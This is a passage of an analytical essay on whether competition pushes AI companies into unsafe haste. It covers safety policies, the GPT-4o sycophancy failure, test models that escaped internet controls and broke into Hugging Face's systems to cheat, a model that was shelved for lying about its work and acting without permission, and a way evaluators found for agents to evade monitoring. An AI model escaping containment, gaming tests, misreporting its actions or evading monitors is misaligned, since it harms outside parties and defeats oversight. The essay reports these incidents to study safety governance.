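| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
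| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown. In Armstrong's model, close races are the most dangerous kind, and the leading companies seem to be in one. Like the cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's models, the promise to match careful competitors works only if companies can see how careful the others are.

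Competition has also spread some safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first safety policy in 2023. It also says that the policy led its staff to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies then built similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, but GovAI, an independent research organisation, agrees that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which made some voluntary promises mandatory.

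Either company can change its promises. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February, so anyone relying on a particular promise has to keep checking that it still applies.

### Did haste cause the GPT-4o failure?

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

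According to OpenAI's account of the failure, published four days later, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander had also seemed fine separately but interacted badly.

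The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions but chose to launch it, which it later called the wrong decision.

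OpenAI's account doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, so the idea that haste played a role is an inference. But a company explaining its own failure has little reason to say that it rushed, so OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that it didn't. The Financial Times had described shorter testing two weeks earlier, and a company that updates its model every few weeks may have little time to follow up a vague doubt. Still, another month of the same tests would probably have produced the same good scores. The immediate causes were a missing test and a decision to trust numbers over experts, and a company could make both mistakes without rushing.

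Competition could have contributed without any time pressure, because a company that competes for users has a reason to train its model on what they like, even when this isn't good for them. That is also an inference, but it fits OpenAI's account of the cause better than haste does.

### Did haste cause the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for ways to cheat on the test.

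OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several contributing causes. Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating, and the models kept trying when a task seemed impossible. OpenAI had not extended all the safeguards in its public products to its internal tests. Its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

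People also missed an earlier warning. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen a model communicating and using the internet without permission. When a related security problem appeared in early July, the people leading the response didn't understand how serious the earlier behaviour was. They fixed the problem they knew about, and testing resumed within days.

OpenAI again mentions no deadline or rival. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release (OpenAI (2026)), so staff can't have been rushing to meet its launch date. They might still have been hurrying to learn from it, or to finish tests that later products depended on. OpenAI resumed the tests soon afterward, much as NASA kept flying the shuttle before it knew why foam was falling off the tank. But NASA's managers knew about the foam, whereas OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't know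 what there was to investigate. This looks more like what Vaughan called "structural secrecy" than a deliberate gamble.

Competition gives OpenAI a possible motive for leaving out the missing safeguards, which slow research and use computing power. After the breach, it introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, it would have to give up about a sixth of the models' work to monitor the rest. None of this shows that OpenAI left the safeguards out for competitive reasons. By its own account, it had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered most dangerous and had misjudged where the danger was.

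Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic's researchers at first saw the breach as proof that their own approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times. Then, in late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also attacked outside companies during tests. Anthropic and Irregular, a start-up that helped run the tests, had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Models from Google and Meta also got into other companies' systems during tests, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

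Haste could explain why these incidents happened at several companies that compete closely with each other. An equally good explanation is that all these companies were testing a new kind of system whose abilities they had underestimated. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the incidents alone, because there is no comparable company that worked without rivals.

### When OpenAI slowed down

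OpenAI had begun to slow some of its work before anyone publicly linked the company to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July 2026 it described pausing a model that had escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also mentions this separate incident. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, during which it strengthened security and moved staff to safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards. Fortune (2026) points out that other research and work on customer products continued.

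OpenAI was also developing GPT-6 Astra, which it feared might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. It paused much of this work until the computers involved met stricter security standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cited a view that no leading company had slowed one of its own models over this risk before, and doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI launched Astra in early September, about a month after it first judged that the model might be this dangerous. It had added safeguards in the meantime, so the launch doesn't prove that OpenAI gave in to commercial pressure, though a month is a short time to show that new safeguards work.

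On 12 September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI behave as intended, wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe (Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026)). Ten days later Anthropic and OpenAI released their new models within hours of each other. The releases contradict the calls for a slowdown less than they seem to, because Amodei had said that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress, and both companies were mainly offering existing levels of ability at a lower price. But they were plainly still competing for customers.

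By then, OpenAI had stopped training again. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in network settings and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Detection was much faster than in July, when models had been getting onto the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to the problem. The response was slower than it might have been, since OpenAI had said in August that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI then halted training, testing and some other uses of its most powerful models. It said training would resume only once it was confident it had fixed the problem,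 according to The Korea Times.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was sometimes dishonest in internal tests about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had tried to make it less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

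This decision is the best evidence that a company can put safety ahead of competition, because OpenAI held back a valuable model at a bad time. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day, and OpenAI's developer conference began the next, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A company can lose customers and its technical lead through a delay like this, as Inc. Russia notes. The decision also suggests that OpenAI had learned from the GPT-4o failure. Before that failure, OpenAI had mostly used its deception tests to track progress, and the results hadn't directly blocked a launch. Afterwards, it promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block one.

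OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. Florida's attorney general, who was already suing the company, had asked a court to stop it from developing new models without extra safeguards. OpenAI also had to apologise to Australia because its models had got into government websites without permission. Another failure would have been more damaging than usual, so we can't tell from the cancellation what OpenAI would have done without that scrutiny. The model might also have sold badly, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. As with nuclear plants, it is easier to be careful about a fault that customers would notice.

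Less is known about Anthropic's delays. According to Business Today, the company says it postponed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security. It also told Axios that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). Outsiders don't know how long the postponement lasted, so they can't judge what the company gave up.

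### What employees think

Many people inside the companies doubt that these measures are enough. In November 2026, Axios published a report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They described unreleased models that were difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared commercial interests would win.

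Others had already spoken publicly. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly after the Hugging Face breach. A colleague, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would gladly give up the value of his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving AI.

These people see models and meetings that outsiders can't, and many would lose money if their warnings slowed the company down. But employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't. A fear that executives will put profit first also doesn't identify a particular test that someone skipped or a warning that someone overruled. The Financial Times sources were more specific because they described how much time testers got.

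OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point, since the model mainly responsible never went on sale. So release dates are a poor measure of how cautious a company is, because it could delay every product and still race its rivals to build more capable models for its own use.

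### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger of AI for their own benefit. In June 2026 both companies warned about AI that could build its own successors, and suggested that the world might need a way to slow development. Anthropic did this three days after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and OpenAI on the day it announced its own filing. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI companies, said the talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a hostile public. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hold back its competitors.

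The June warnings on their own are weak evidence of caution. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can make it sound impressive, and Anthropic proposed a pause only if no competitor used it to get ahead, a condition few people expected the industry to meet soon. Marketing is a less convincing explanation for actions that require a sacrifice, such as resigning or cancelling a product. Even so, some of those actions could have had a second motive. Sceptics told Hindustan Times that the companies had financial reasons to postpone their listings, and a training pause also frees expensive chips for other work.

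The warnings didn't obviously attract investors, if that was their purpose. Anthropic's shares fell below their original price for the first time on the day Axios published its November report, according to IBTimes UK. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the employees who spoke to Axios weren't speaking for the company.

### How far can competition explain the record?

Competition most clearly affected the companies' commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote in their policies that what they do may depend on their rivals. Competition probably also shortened testing, but the evidence for this comes largely from anonymous sources and reporters' explanations of why testing was shortened. Haste could have caused the faults described in the documents on the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach, but such faults also occur without it.

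More failures would probably have come to light after 2025 even if competition had stayed the same. Models became more capable, so they could do more damage when a safeguard failed. Companies also monitored them more closely and investigated more past incidents. OpenAI's record may look worse than others' partly because it published long accounts of its failures.

The companies could settle much of this by sharing information they already have: when they planned to launch each model, how long people tested it, which objections managers overruled, and when they learned of a rival's plans. Researchers could then test whether models launched soon after a rival's got less testing and caused more trouble than similar models launched at other times, much as Hill and Stein did with protein structures. They would need this information even for models that passed their tests and caused no trouble.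 Outsiders often can't tell whether a company tested a model for less time because its tools had improved or because a competitor was about to launch.

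## Which measures keep fast projects accurate and safe?

Measures can protect a hurried project by relieving time pressure, reducing the reward for being first, or catching errors before they do much harm. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, did all three and had two vaccines in use within a year. The measures that AI companies adopted in 2026 mostly catch errors and leave each company with nearly as much reason to hurry as before. A rule on speed that applied to all companies could give them less reason to hurry, but it would be hard to enforce and might favour the companies already ahead.

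### A fast project that kept its checks

A company developing a vaccine normally tests a candidate on animals, then on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and builds up production only once the vaccine looks likely to succeed. It spends much of the time waiting for results and raising money, because most candidates fail and companies don't want to pay for a factory to make a vaccine that doesn't work.

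The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to remove these waits. It backed six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, so a flaw in one technology would not end the programme. Some companies ran animal studies at the same time as human trials. The government also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a vaccine failed, its doses would be thrown away, so making them early put money at risk, not patients. The budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by October. Saving even a few weeks was valuable because COVID-19 killed more than 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

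The companies kept the large trials at full size. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech recruited about 43,500 volunteers and gave half of them the vaccine and half a placebo. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. The strength of such a result depends on the number of cases rather than how long the trial lasts, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trial got enough cases in under four months.

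The FDA announced in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. In October it also asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This made authorisation before the November election practically impossible. The White House reportedly objected, but the FDA published the requirement. Nine companies had already promised not to apply until a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The promise was easy to keep because the FDA would probably have turned down anyone who broke it.

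Even a trial of this size can miss rare harms. If none of about 21,700 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, it could still affect as many as one person in 7,000. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in a few people per million. Doctors and regulators noticed this only in April 2021, after nearly seven million Americans had received the vaccine, and regulators then paused its use. Haste may also have contributed to a manufacturing failure at a Baltimore plant, where a contractor making two companies' vaccines contaminated up to 15 million doses. Tests detected the contamination before anyone received them.

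The US government's vaccine contracts made being first less important. The government ordered 100 million doses from each of several companies, and agreed to pay Pfizer only for doses delivered after authorisation. Moderna still sold hundreds of millions of doses, even though the FDA authorised its vaccine a week after Pfizer's.

AI developers could copy some of this. They could pay for testers, chips and test environments long before a model is ready, so that testing doesn't have to wait. But they have no agreed measure of safety comparable to a vaccine trial's count of how many people fall ill in two otherwise similar groups. A vaccine also stays the same after its trial, while a company may update a model every few weeks. And the United States does not require frontier models to be approved before release. The president set up a system of government checks in June 2026, but Crowell & Moring's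 *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. An AI company that overlapped development and release could therefore put the public at risk as well as its own money.

### Credit for coming second

Some scientific journals also reduce the reward for being first. *PLOS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider a paper even if a rival had published the same finding up to six months earlier. Its editors argued that a second paper is valuable because it independently confirms the first. *eLife* and the EMBO journals have similar policies. These policies also help to catch errors, since two teams that rushed in different ways are unlikely to make the same mistake.

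Nobody seems to have measured whether these policies make scientists take more time. The effect may be modest, because a journal can promise to consider a paper but can't make other scientists cite it or make a hiring committee value it equally. The six-month limit also leaves many scientists out. If two teams spend equally long on a project and one starts up to a year after the other, with every gap equally likely, the later team would be protected only half of the time. Scientists would also have to know about the policy when they decide how long to work, and the structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated the penalty for losing.

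A good test would compare fields where most leading journals adopted such a policy with similar fields where they didn't, using a measure of quality that authors can't manipulate. The Protein Data Bank could provide that measure.

### Written instructions for coding agents

A team can also prevent errors without changing what its rivals do. For example, AI coding agents start each session without information about a project's conventions unless somebody has written them down. Many teams now store these conventions in configuration files alongside their code. A file might list coding standards or the steps for changing a database safely.

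Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, tested whether such files go with better code. They first developed a four-level scale using 441 private projects at 27 organisations:

- Level 1 projects have no configuration files for AI.
- Level 2 projects have rules, settings or coding standards.
- Level 3 projects also define specialised agents or reusable commands.
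- Level 4 projects have workflows in which several agents pass work to each other.

They then used the scale to reanalyse the open-source projects from Agarwal, He and Vasilescu's earlier study of autonomous agents. They could classify 509 of the 518 projects that had adopted agents.

Agents sped up development in projects with and without configuration files, increasing commits by 28% to 38%. Quality suffered less in projects with the files, though the files may not have been the cause. Among projects that had not used AI tools before, code complexity rose by 27% in those with the files and 53% in those without them. Warnings about possible faults rose 1.7 times as much in projects without the files.

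The study doesn't show that the files caused the difference. Teams that write down their rules may also have tested their code more thoroughly or used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues accept both possibilities and present the result as a hypothesis for others to test. In the private projects, teams never changed 74% of the files after first saving them. This could mean that a few pages of instructions stay useful with little upkeep, or that the files are mainly a sign of a well-organized team. An experiment that gave such files to a random half of the projects in it could settle whether the files cause the difference.

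The files still seem worth writing because they take so little effort. If they work, the people who review an agent's code have fewer problems to find, which relieves time pressure on them. They would not remove the problem, because complexity still rose by 27% in projects that had them.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI now uses safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model starts in a restricted research environment, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to the public. It must pass a safety review before each move. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It also has its strongest models keep trying to break out to find weaknesses.

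The Hugging Face breach is a good reason to review models before employees use them, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for sale. A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. Under a safety-case rule, their doubts about the O-rings should have been enough to stop the flight.

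A safety case depends on the judgment of the people who assess it. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the case had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, the same mistake NASA made about falling foam.

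OpenAI writes its own safety cases and decides whether they are good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so outsiders can't tell how often anyone rejects a safety case. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this does happen.

Safety cases and reviews catch errors before they reach more people. They add work, so they relieve time pressure only if managers let launch dates move. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, which is encouraging. But if a company commits to a launch date first, its reviewers will face the same time pressure as FDA staff near a deadline. Spreading out launches would help, much as spreading drug approvals over the year might.

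### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors can check whether a company's own reviews are honest. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have this access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports.

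OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they cover four organisations:

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the largest reinforcement learning run |
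| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after post-training |
| Goodfire | Examine what happens inside models during training |

Apollo's terms are the clearest. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

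Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk only to employees OpenAI approves. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no set standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

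What an assessor learns from interviews depends heavily on who chooses the employees. Suppose three of a company's 100 safety staff know that managers cut a test short. An assessor who interviews 20 of the 100 at random has a 49% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company chooses the 20, the chance may be close to zero, and the assessor cannot calculate it. Internal messages would be especially useful for studying haste because they could show whether people objected to a launch date and how managers replied.

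Outside reviewers can find real faults even with limited access. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the researchers it had since fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

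Assessors are another way to catch errors later. They may also slightly discourage haste, because a company that cuts corners risks a critical report. But none of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a launch. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI controls too much of what assessors may investigate. That criticism of their independence seems fair, but the July findings show that their work is not useless.

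### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents these assessments partly as a way of keeping a promise to the government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company is to have four layers of protection:

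1. "Robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
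4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet and set safety standards. They wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not the law required it, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The agreement has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge, names no auditors and doesn't specify what they should test. It also doesn't require companies to publish the results. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the leading companies already had all four layers and had publicly asked for stricter rules than the ones they signed. If so, the Accord changed little when it was signed,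 but it may still make dropping an auditor later more embarrassing for a company.

Gan makes a different criticism, which would apply even if every company kept its word. The Accord's audits may improve safety work, but they don't limit speed, so each company gains as much as before by going faster. Labs in Gan's model would also offset part of any safety improvement by speeding up, as they do when they have to spend more on safety. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the three labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, the labs raise the share of compute they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan considers, the faster pace cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

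This argument is right about incentives but may understate what audits can do. The labs in the model never have to wait for approval. A real audit takes time, and if it finds a serious fault, the company may postpone a launch, as OpenAI did in September after its internal tests. An auditor with the power to refuse approval would limit speed in practice, as the FDA did for vaccines. The Accord doesn't give its auditors that power, and making its four layers compulsory wouldn't change this.

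### One company's restraint and a common rule

Gan also calculates how much one lab could achieve by slowing down alone. The table compares this with a rule that holds all three labs to the same share of compute for capability research. Without restraint, the labs use 50% of their compute for this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Share used by the restrained lab | Share used by each rival | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three follow the rule |
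|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, it achieves 27% of what the common rule would, which is a reasonable share for a single lab. But by Gan's formulas, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 1%, while its rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18. A company with investors is unlikely to accept this for long. Under the common rule, no lab falls behind, so each keeps its one-in-three chance.

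A common rule therefore relieves time pressure and removes much of the reward for speed. In the model, labs could get the same result without a limit if each published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research because its discoveries would speed up everyone. The structural-genomics groups do a less extreme version of this with proteins. Gan notes that real companies would publish late or keep some findings private, which would bring back part of the race, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

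### Can anyone enforce a common rule?

A rule that slows every lab makes cheating more rewarding, because a lab that secretly speeds up has slow rivals. Suppose all three labs agree to use only 0.06% of their compute for capability research, and one secretly uses 5%. By Gan's formulas, the cheating lab finishes in about 33 months instead of 69, and its chance of winning the prize rises from 33% to about 88%. To catch it, an inspector would have to notice that one chip in twenty was doing capability research, in data centres where the other chips may be running similar models for customers.

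A milder rule would be easier to enforce. If the labs agreed to a limit of 7.7%, which delays them by only a year, hiding another 5% would raise the cheat's chance from 33% to about 39%. But this limit would reduce the risk much less, to 47%. Regulators would therefore have to choose between a strict rule that tempts every lab to cheat and a milder one that leaves much of the risk.

Voluntary arrangements are especially likely to break down. Structural biologists stopped respecting each other's claims to a protein as their field grew, even though they had far less money at stake than AI developers do. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to limit their research may look like a cartel. Gan thinks authorities could distinguish an agreement about safety or the pace of research from one about prices, but doesn't claim that exempting such agreements from competition law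 would be harmless.

Governments can also punish companies after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, is investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November over what it described as 80 incidents of lost control. Companies have less to gain from reckless speed if they may have to pay for the harm it causes, and this approach doesn't require anyone to measure how they use their chips. Financial penalties work less well for the largest disasters, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

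### Foreign rivals and incumbents

An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that leading closed American models were about four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these open-weight models come from China. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would take the lead under a rule that delayed American companies by a year. The American industry would then be in the same position as the one restrained lab in Gan's table. The risk is smaller if the followers rely heavily on the leaders' ideas, because they might then slow down too. A short delay, or an agreement that included China, would also reduce the risk.

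Established companies might also use safety rules against competitors. If an audit programme cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the audits, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. AI Central argues that turning the Accord into law would let its signatories write rules that they already meet. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a "moat". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let AI companies form a "safety cartel", though he thinks many of their concerns are genuine.

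A rule's design is a better guide to whether it would work than the motives of the company proposing it, because a company can be right about a danger and also profit from the remedy. A rule that applies only to the most capable models, or to the largest training runs, would spare most small companies. Public officials could write the standards instead of the companies, as von Thun prefers, and could fund the auditors so that new developers don't have to pay them.

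Even well-designed rules face a harder conflict between safety and competition. In Gan's main model, and in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors make the race more dangerous. A rule that kept new companies out could therefore make AI safer by reducing competition, which would also make the existing companies richer. Competition authorities would normally try to prevent that, and they can't use these models to work out how much extra safety would justify higher prices and a few very powerful companies.
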